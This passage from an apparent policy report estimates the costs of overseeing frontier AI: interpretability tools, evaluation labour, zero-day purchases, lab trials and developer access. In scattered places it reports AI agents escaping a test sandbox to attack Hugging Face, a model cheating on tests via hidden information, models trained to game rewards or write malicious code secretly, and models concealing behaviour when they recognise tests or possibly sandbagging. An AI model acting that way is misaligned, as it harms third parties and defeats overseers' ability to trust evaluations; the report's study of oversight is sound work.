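The cheapest method is the linear probe. Researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit one weight to each of the d numbers, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Fitting 13,000 weights takes almost no computing, so nearly all the cost comes from running the model on the examples. Running 4,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each costs about $4, assuming the same rates as the $54 million figure (25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour).

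### The price of one dictionary

A probe can find only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns M features from the activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. The set of features is known as a dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the network as two steps:

features = σ(W₁ × activations + b₁)

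rebuilt activations = W₂ × features + b₂

The function σ sets most of the features to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between the rebuilt and real activations, plus a penalty for every nonzero feature. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each list of activations with a few entries from its dictionary.

W₁ and W₂ each contain d × M numbers, which makes about 2dM parameters. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, as it does for a language model, so training on T tokens takes 12dMT. Researchers also have to run the language model over the same tokens to collect its activations, at 2N FLOP per token:

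cost of one dictionary ≈ 2NT + 12dMT.

Running the language model and training the dictionary take equal amounts of computing when the dictionary's size, M, is N ÷ (6d). Training the dictionary takes most of the computing when M is larger, and running the model does when M is smaller.

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has about 2.6 billion parameters. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives its width as 2,304. Collecting activations from the model and training a dictionary on them cost the same when the dictionary has about 188,000 features. A dictionary of 16,384 features trained on 4 billion tokens costs about $50, nearly all of it for collecting activations. One with a million features, trained on 16 billion tokens, costs about $1,230, and training accounts for 85% of that.

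These prices may be somewhat high. Lieberum and colleagues reached a utilisation of 50.8% on one of their mid-sized dictionaries, twice the rate assumed here. The formula also counts every feature for every token, although nearly all of them are zero. Software that skips the zeros can save at most five-sixths of the training cost, because the first step still has to calculate all M features to find out which are active. Using fewer tokens also lowers the cost. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* trains the decoders of its dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on about 50 million tokens, after measuring general statistics of the activations on 500 million.

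### Every layer of a small model

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) shows how these small amounts of computing add up. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders at three points in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in a few layers of the 27B model. They produced more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in how many features may be active at once. The whole project used more than 20% as much computing as training GPT-3.

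GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula. A fifth of that compute costs about $140,000 at the same rates. The dictionary formula gives roughly the same total as that fifth. Nearly half of the total comes from the largest item, which is dictionaries of 131,072 features at all 126 points in Gemma 2 9B, with about five versions of each.

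Google DeepMind (2024) also gives the total as about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B. That training figure excludes the computing a larger model used to produce training labels for the 9B model, as well as the training of the other two Gemma models the programme covered. The share would be lower if it were based on all the computing used to train the three models.

It would be a mistake to apply 15% to a frontier model. In a standard design, a model with L layers of width d has about 12Ld² parameters. Dividing the cost of dictionaries at three points in every layer by the cost of pretraining on D tokens gives

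(3L × 12dMT) ÷ (6 × 12Ld² × D) = MT ÷ 2dD.

If researchers keep the number of features in proportion to the model's width and train the dictionaries on a fixed number of tokens, the dictionaries' share of pretraining cost falls as developers pretrain the model on more data. The large dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B had about 37 features per unit of width. At that density, the hypothetical model would need 475,000 features at each of 300 points. Training five versions of these dictionaries on 8 billion tokens would cost about $2 million, or 3.7% of the cost of pretraining.

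Storage can be a bigger obstacle than chips. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once, and they expected this to hold in general. That result probably depends on owning the disks. Eight billion tokens of activations from one point in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, which would cost around $2,200 a month to store at an assumed cloud price of $20 per terabyte. Regenerating them costs about $320 in computing, and the same pass also produces the activations for every other layer. An overseer that rents its equipment might therefore save money by regenerating activations instead of storing them.

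Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters for the project. If each parameter was trained on 8 billion tokens, the most common figure in the first Gemma Scope, training took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or about $110,000. Storing the data would cost about $2.2 million a month at the assumed cloud price.

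### Following a computation through the layers

A dictionary lists the features active at one point in the model, but it doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Circuit tracing tries to show these links by replacing parts of the model with networks that are easier to follow. One such network, the transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a component's output from its input. With the attention patterns held fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features are just multiplications and additions, so researchers can calculate how much each feature contributed to a later one.

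Training a separate transcoder for each layer takes about as much computing as training a dictionary of the same size. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemma Scope 2* that cross-layer transcoders explain a prediction with fewer features than separate ones, which makes the explanation easier to read. But they need a set of output weights for every pair of layers, so the number of parameters and the computing needed by a straightforward implementation both grow with the square of the number of layers.

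A cross-layer transcoder has (L + 3) ÷ 4 times as many parameters as separate transcoders with the same number of features per layer, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, that is about 26 times as many. On the hypothetical model, one version of the separate transcoders, with 475,000 features per layer and trained on 8 billion tokens, would cost about $130,000. A cross-layer transcoder would cost about $3.4 million.

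McDougall and colleagues use software that skips inactive features, so the effective computing grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the network itself stays the same size. The hypothetical cross-layer transcoder would have about 32 trillion parameters. Standard training needs 16 bytes per parameter, so it would fill the memory of more than 6,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models. For all five models, it also trained a type of network that covers four layers and needs less computing, starting from the single-layer dictionaries it already had.

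### The large dictionaries of 2024

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each built very large dictionaries for a single layer of a commercial model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. The latest version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's largest had 34 million features, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of those 34 million features ever became active in a long sample of text, while 93% of their own did.

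A dictionary like OpenAI's would cost about $260,000 on the hypothetical model, or 0.5% of the cost of pretraining. Placing a dictionary at three points in each of the model's 100 layers would cost about $67 million, or 125% of the cost of pretraining, even with only one version of each.

Gao and colleagues also give a figure of 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which measures the dictionary's quality, not the compute used to train it. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. So even 16 million features left out a good deal of what GPT-4 uses.

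Adding features is expensive because larger dictionaries also need more training data. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens required grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Total training cost therefore grows as the number of features to the power 1.65, so a dictionary with ten times the features costs about 45 times as much. On one layer of the hypothetical model, 160 million features would cost about $10 million, and 1.6 billion would cost around eight times as much as pretraining. The estimate for 1.6 billion is probably too low, because Gao and colleagues point out that the power must eventually rise, or each feature would have almost no data to learn from.

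This makes Anthropic's judgement from 2024 believable. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic said that finding a full set of features with the techniques it had then would be cost-prohibitive, because it would take far more computing than training the model did. DailyAI quotes the researchers as saying they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features. If a thorough study has to find every feature, interpreting a model costs more than training it. But nobody knows how many features a full set would contain, and overseeing a model doesn't require all of them, such as the ones for French grammar.

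Researchers also have to work out what the features mean. McDougall and colleagues have a language model describe a feature from passages that activate it, then check whether the description can be used to identify other passages that activate the feature. If that took 5,000 tokens per feature, 16 million features would need 80 billion tokens. At the price of $4.50 per million tokens that was used for agent tests, this would cost $360,000, more than the dictionary would. Using a cheaper model or describing only the features that are active during a safety test would reduce the cost.

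### A lens for about $1,500

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a way to search without labels that needs much less computing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the model's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over many texts to keep the general tendency to mention a concept and remove what is peculiar to any one text. The result for each layer is a single d × d matrix, J, that stands in for all the layers above it. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words.

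In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five answers 88% of the time. This is good evidence that the lens finds something the model uses, at least when it answers a direct question.

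The published recipe is detailed enough to estimate the cost. It uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens and needs one backward pass for each of the d numbers in the output. These passes only trace signals between layers and don't calculate changes to the parameters, so each takes about 2N FLOP per token. The total is about

2 × N × d × 128,000,

which for the hypothetical model is 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or $1,500, and covers every layer at once. Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as 10 sequences were enough to beat two older tools of the same kind, which would bring the price down to about $15. One of those older tools, the logit lens, needs no preparation at all and finds much of the same content in the later layers. *JLence*, one programmer's public repository, describes a version running on a laptop, with open models of up to 9 billion parameters. It is weak evidence about the quality of the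 readings, but it fits the low price.

The low price of using the lens doesn't include the cost of inventing it. Sixteen people wrote the paper. They tried several ways of calculating and averaging the effects, repeated the main results on other Claude models, and trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders for some of the experiments. If each spent 1,000 hours on it, at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the labour alone would cost $1.6 million, about a thousand times the cost of applying the method to a new model. The code is public, so an overseer can avoid that expense.

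Dictionaries are also cheaper to reuse than to build. Developers often train several chat models from one pretrained model, and McDougall and colleagues made their dictionaries for chat models by fine-tuning those they had trained on the pretrained versions. A new pretrained model needs new dictionaries, but perhaps not many. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 features on a few layers for finding features connected to a particular behaviour. Training four dictionaries of that size on the hypothetical model, with 8 billion tokens, would cost about $10,000. However, that advice is for models with at most 27 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

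| Work on the hypothetical model | Cost | Share of $54 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, 4,000 prompts | $4 | less than 0.00001% |
| Jacobian lens, all layers | $1,500 | 0.003% |
| 262,000 features at four layers | $10,000 | 0.02% |
| 16 million features at one layer | $260,000 | 0.5% |
| 475,000 features at 300 points, five versions | $2 million | 3.7% |
| Cross-layer transcoder, without skipping inactive features | $3.4 million | 6.4% |
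| 16 million features at 300 points | $67 million | 125% |

### Expensive methods don't always find more

In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team that had helped build Gemma Scope published a discouraging comparison of sparse autoencoders with simple probes. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders could beat the probes at a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that hadn't appeared in training. They also created harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking the model only to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

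Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single feature from the dictionary couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues applied them to activations rebuilt by the dictionary, so the dictionary seems to have lost information the task needed.

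The dictionary did help the team notice a flaw in the data. The harmful and harmless training examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a detector could have relied on formatting instead of harmfulness. Smith and colleagues corrected the formatting before the comparison, and this correction may have helped the linear probes. They thought they could probably have found the flaw without a dictionary, given more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study from the same year, found that simple methods could spot such flaws about as well, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of simple detectors didn't consistently improve the results.

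Spending more to make sparse autoencoders rebuild a model's activations more accurately may not give developers a better account of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from mostly the wrong features.

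Smith and colleagues concluded that their field had probably put too much into sparse autoencoders, and they gave fundamental work on them a lower priority. They kept the technique for investigating strange behaviour, which is also one of the uses McDougall and colleagues propose for Gemma Scope 2. This makes sense because the comparison tested a concept that the researchers could name and label in advance. An overseer can build a good probe for harmful requests for a few dollars, but not for a hidden aim that nobody has thought of. A dictionary or a lens might justify its cost when looking for such aims.

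Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on a similar problem, using two models that had been trained to misbehave. One had learned to get high scores from the biased scoring systems used in its training, and the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In safety tests of other models, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared when the model hadn't said it recognised a test. Suppressing those internal signals could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed.

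These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew what the two models had been trained to do, and it is easier to notice that "bias" matters in a list of words when you expect it. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The signals it picks up never account for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, so it could miss a hidden aim that works through the rest.

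### Access is often the harder limit

The computing needed to study every layer of a model has been an obstacle for outsiders. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope partly because the cost of training so many dictionaries was limiting research outside industry. Anyone studying Gemma 2 can now use these dictionaries instead of training their own, but they don't help with closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, which an overseer would most need to examine.

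Every method in the table, even the $4 probe, needs the model's activations, which most developers of closed models don't give to customers. An overseer with the parameters could run a probe, the lens and four modest dictionaries on the hypothetical model for $12,000, but an overseer with only public access couldn't run any of them, even with $100 million. As with fine-tuning, the overseer needs either the parameters or the developer's cooperation. That cooperation can include letting outsiders work inside the company, as OpenAI has done with the interpretability company Goodfire.

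An overseer would also benefit from knowing how the developer trained the model, because training can change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the lens. Removing those signals undid most of the improvement, so in this case the readings reflected a real change. But a developer that trained a model specifically to produce reassuring readings might make such words appear without improving the model's behaviour, and an overseer who saw only the lens would have trouble telling the difference.

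## How much human work and specialist material does testing take?

An overseer with full access to a model still needs tasks to give it, a safe place to run them and people who can judge the results. These can easily cost more than the computing in the first round of a test on long tasks, and some are hard to get quickly at any price.

### One task from idea to result

One of METR's software tasks requires an agent to write functions that process payments from different time zones and in different currencies without counting any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to write the code. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, criticises the conclusions people draw from METR's work but admires the tasks, which experts proposed, vetted and edited over several rounds. METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished so that developers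 can't train future models on them.

The evaluator then builds the sealed test environment. A poorly sealed environment can harm other people as well as spoil the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents eventually took part, Business Standard reports.

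Next, people attempt the task so that the evaluator knows how hard it is. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. Failed attempts don't count in the mean, but the evaluator still pays for them.

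Someone also has to write a program that scores the result and check it for ways an agent could cheat. Once the program works, scoring another run costs almost nothing. But automatic scoring limits the kinds of task that can be used. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that this makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements.

METR's staff repeat the remaining steps for every model. They connect the model, choose a scaffold using a small practice set, and launch six runs of each task, roughly 1,000 in all. The runs take about a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check the results. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that look like cheating, and staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to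 change their scores. According to Business Standard, METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by accessing hidden information. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks.

| Step | When the evaluator pays |
| --- | --- |
| Idea and specification | once per task |
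| Test environment and scoring program | once per task, plus repairs |
| Human attempts | once per task |
| Connecting the model and choosing a scaffold | every model |
| Agent runs | every model |
| Checks for cheating and reading of transcripts | every model |

Test tasks may need more work after they are built. In January, ten months after first publishing results from its collection of 170 tasks, METR (2026) removed 15, updated 53 and added 73. It dropped or changed 40% of the original tasks, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or an agent could easily cheat. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, AISI's free alternative, and compared five models on both systems to check whether the switch affected the results. Two of the five scored significantly lower on Inspect. In February, METR reported that the newest models could do almost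 all of even the enlarged collection, so it needed longer tasks again.

### Few long tasks have measured human times

METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, shows how much human work it can take to compare AI models carefully with experts. For its seven machine-learning research tasks, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by human experts, who scored zero in about a fifth of them. At $150 an hour, the 71 attempts would cost $85,200.

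METR hasn't been able to measure longer tasks as thoroughly. In January 2026 its collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. The earlier version had measured times for six of 14. The human times in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues are also mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

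Using estimated human times instead of measured ones may reduce precision only modestly. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals on models' time horizons by only 14%. Adding long tasks narrowed the intervals much more, even though fewer long tasks had measured times. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times METR's best estimate with the old set of tasks to 2.3 times with the new one. Similarly, METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. An evaluator with a fixed budget probably gains more precision by building another long task than by timing people on existing ones.

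However, these intervals don't reveal an error that affects every task in the same direction. If the people who estimate the times are consistently too optimistic about how fast an expert would be, every time horizon comes out too short. Timing real people guards against this, but ErnestScribbler's analysis implies that their speeds on the same task typically vary by a factor of about 2.3. Averaging three people's times reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and averaging ten reduces it to about 1.3. Witkin objects that METR's sample of people is biased towards its own peers, and hiring a broader group of experts would add to the cost.

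Some evidence suggests that human times are worth collecting for long tasks, which cost the most to time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human times with how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Knowing whether a task takes a person 5 or 20 minutes is therefore little help in predicting whether an AI system can do it, but knowing whether it takes 5 or 20 hours helps a good deal. Many of the longest times were estimates, so the result also suggests that informed guesses put tasks in at least roughly the right order.

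### Timing people against running agents

Suppose an evaluator builds 50 tasks that each take an expert a 40-hour week, and pays three experts to attempt each one. METR has assumed $150 an hour for expert labour in separate research, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the human attempts cost

50 × 3 × 40 × $150 = $900,000.

Five agent runs per task, at the $200 a run estimated earlier for a limit of a billion tokens, cost

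50 × 5 × $200 = $50,000.

For the first model, then, timing people costs 18 times as much as running the agent. But the evaluator pays for the human attempts only once, so after 18 models it has spent as much on computing as on timing people. METR added eight models to its chart between February and May 2026. An evaluator working at that pace could reach 18 within a year, if the tasks stayed useful for that long.

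The result depends heavily on pay, the number of tasks people attempt and the price of a run. Lee gives METR's minimum pay as $50 an hour. The Decoder describes research in which METR capped agents' spending at $10,000 a run, including the computing for the agents' own experiments.

| Change to the example | Human attempts | Agent runs per model | Models tested before computing catches up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
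| None | $900,000 | $50,000 | 18 |
| Pay of $50 an hour | $300,000 | $50,000 | 6 |
| People attempt only 5 of the 50 tasks | $90,000 | $50,000 | 2 |
| $4,500 a run (a billion tokens, no stored input) | $900,000 | $1.1 million | 1 |
| $10,000 a run | $900,000 | $2.5 million | 1 |

In the first round, computing costs more than the human attempts only if a run costs more than $3,600. Longer tasks don't necessarily change this, because the cost of human attempts rises in proportion to task length. If an agent's token use rises with task length to a power between 0.7 and 1, as in AISI's fit, the first round's computing cost never reaches the cost of the human attempts. If the power were 1.5, the two costs would be equal when each task took a person about six and a half years.

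The $900,000 also leaves out the work of designing, building and debugging the tasks. If that took 120 hours per task, which is a guess, 50 tasks would cost another $900,000 at the same hourly rate. Three people working for two weeks to test each new model would add $36,000, nearly as much as the agent runs cost. The first round would then cost about $1.9 million, which is 3.5% of the hypothetical $54 million training run, or 0.04% of what OpenAI spent on development compute in 2024. Less than 3% of the $1.9 million would go to computing.

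Computing may be an even smaller share of METR's costs. Major AI companies give it free computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help with testing their models, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR can use the credits for agent runs but not to pay contractors.

### Unpublished flaws in software

Some tests also need materials that few people sell. A hacking test built on known software flaws partly measures memory, because the flaws may have appeared in the model's training data. Testers can avoid this by using zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company to use zero-days in a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. He said doing this responsibly would mean buying them on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000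 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

A benchmark with 20 of these flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 1.9% to 3.7% of the $54 million training run. This is one executive's estimate for a product his company had not yet built, so the true cost could be quite different. A zero-day also loses its value as soon as the software's maker finds and fixes it, whereas a payment-processing task stays useful until models master it. If a public institute kept a serious flaw secret, everyone who uses the software would remain exposed, but reporting the flaw would ruin the test.

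One frontier AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. Evaluators would then pay for computing instead of buying flaws, but they would be running a capable hacking agent against other people's systems. They could instead plant flaws in private copies of real programs. This is safer and probably much cheaper, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

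### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Testing whether AI helps a beginner with dangerous biology takes volunteers, a laboratory and months of work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that ran from June to August 2025 and randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted five practical tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

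Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

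If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 635 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is about four times the 153 who took part. Assuming each participant works 100 hours at $30 an hour, wages would be about $460,000 for 153 people and about $1.9 million for 635, not including laboratory space, supplies and supervisors.

A shortage of time is harder to fix than a shortage of money, because cells grow no faster at a well-funded institute. The paper came out in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began, and by then developers had released stronger models. An overseer that wanted a laboratory result for each new flagship model before release would have to delay the release by months or accept results from an older model.

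Trials are faster when all the work happens on a computer. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. At $150 an hour, each participant would cost $1,200. The trial measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, which is useful to an overseer deciding whether a release raises the risk, but not how much either model helps compared with no AI. The result comes from a pilot on a single task, so it is better evidence that the method is practical than of the exact speed-up.

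### Enough money, too few researchers

METR's trouble with hiring suggests that a larger budget doesn't quickly produce more evaluation. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funds but was struggling to find enough talented researchers to hire. Business Standard, which relays the interview, adds that METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 and has since secured commitments of about $71 million, enough to pay one person the top salary for about 140 years.

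AI developers want to hire the same people as evaluators do. METR says that its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI companies, but developers can also offer shares, which may be worth far more after a successful stock-market listing. A government institute bound by public-sector pay scales would probably find hiring even harder. METR's experience doesn't prove a general shortage, since it may simply have very high standards. But evaluators need people who can build tasks that the best models can't yet do and notice when a model is cheating, and few people have had much practice at either.

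It is also hard to find contractors to time on long tasks. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, which is affordable, but he doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to quit their jobs to spend several weeks on a task.

### Can AI do the evaluators' work?

The shortage of people would matter much less if models could design and run the tests themselves. Models designed evaluations for METR's November 2026 update, but its staff found no use for any of them. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that calls for judgement.

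More encouragingly, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR would need to use a design in its own research. Faisal also notes that the update included few tasks of this kind, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

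AI already helps with narrower parts of the work, such as marking PaperBench answers and flagging possible cheating. For very long runs, evaluators have no real alternative to using it. In *CFAgentBench*, about 3% of the tokens were the agent's own output. At that share, the agent would write about 22 million words in a billion-token run, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need 1,500 hours to read them. At $150 an hour, that would cost $225,000, at least 50 times the price of the run. Evaluators therefore have to let software choose which passages people read, and they will miss whatever it fails to flag.

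Models may also be able to replace some human timing. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how much work each improvement had taken. According to The Decoder, both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, although METR calls the figure very uncertain. Asking a model costs almost nothing compared with $900,000 of human attempts. The agreement is promising, but nobody knew the true figure, and the model and the contributors could have made the same mistake.

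OpenAI's figures on its own research suggest that the benefit will be uneven. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Monitoring is similar to supervising a large batch of test runs, and the coding is closer to building a test environment. If evaluation work follows the same pattern, people will still be building the environments for some time after agents take over routine supervision. OpenAI's researchers still find agents very valuable. In a survey, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

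Evaluators can get much of this benefit by working alongside AI, even if it can't yet replace them. With the 1.8-fold speed-up from METR's pilot, the $900,000 of design work in the example would fall to $500,000. Timing human experts would cost as much as before, because they have to work without the newest AI for their times to serve as a human baseline.

An overseer also has to consider which model it uses, because a model that can deliberately do badly on a test might also design weak tests or overlook cheating by a copy of itself. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, but the overseer would still need people to check a sample of its work.

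## Can overseers use the developer's resources instead of matching them?

A developer already has most of what an overseer lacks: chips, the model's parameters, the records of its training, and staff who can explain them. If the developer shares these, the overseer's main expense is a few good evaluators. But the developer also sets the conditions, including what the evaluators may look at and publish.

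### Free credits and things without a price

The simplest way for a developer to share its resources with overseers is to let them use its models for free. METR gets free credits from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research*.

Free tokens cost a developer much less than they save an overseer. The most expensive long-task test described earlier used 500 billion tokens, with a list price of $2.25 million. If serving tokens costs the developer about a seventh of what customers pay, as it did for Anthropic on average in the first half of 2026, giving those tokens away would cost about $330,000. The cost is higher if the developer has to turn away paying customers to free up the chips.

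Developers can also lend overseers things that have no market price because nobody sells them, such as unreleased checkpoints (copies of a model saved during or after training), records of incidents, internal software, and time with the people who trained the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer shared its most capable internal models and let METR read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The developers also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the assessment periodically, so it doesn't have to finish before a particular model's release. The developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

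### Testing from outside

Outside testers usually work through a connection to a model shortly before its release. In 2026, some reported that they had days instead of weeks to test, and that they shared connections that limited how fast they could send requests.

A larger budget doesn't overcome such a limit. To process 500 billion tokens in five days, testers would have to run about 70 million tokens a minute around the clock. If the developer capped them at 10 million a minute (an illustrative figure), the same test would take five weeks.

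Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model in February. Those dates come from the system card, the developer's published account of the model's tests, which Ivanov quotes in an online post. Apollo couldn't properly assess whether the model was aligned because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. More time might not have solved this, but records of the model's ordinary work inside Anthropic might have helped, since that work wasn't a test.

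A government institute such as AISI can run into similar limits. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI couldn't properly test the final version, and the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. AISI had the expertise to test the fix, and more chips wouldn't have given it access to the final version.

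### Working inside the developer

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with nearly the same access as the developer's staff. Several arrangements from the second half of 2026 come close to this, though some fall well short.

| Arrangement | Team and time | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (pilot) | one researcher each, July 21 to August 11 | internal code, documents, some technical staff | a broad summary |
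| METR at Anthropic (study of research speed) | about 2.5 full-time staff, August 12 to October 29 | data on models, training and staffing, about 15 interviews | conclusions, with any non-public detail open to redaction |
| METR at Anthropic (embedded evaluators) | six people, announced October 15 | roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | no veto, narrowly defined redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | six people for four months | checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, researchers | two reports, with confidential detail open to redaction |
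| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, some unreleased models | nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

In the pilot at OpenAI, two researchers from METR and Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including its monitoring of its own agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page private report. The work would have taken them about 240 hours, which would cost $36,000 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier. Someone testing the finished model from outside could hardly have found these weaknesses, because they were in the company's own systems.

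The broadcaster CNA reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. They used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI could also redact their public summary, and they weren't free to disclose what it had removed.

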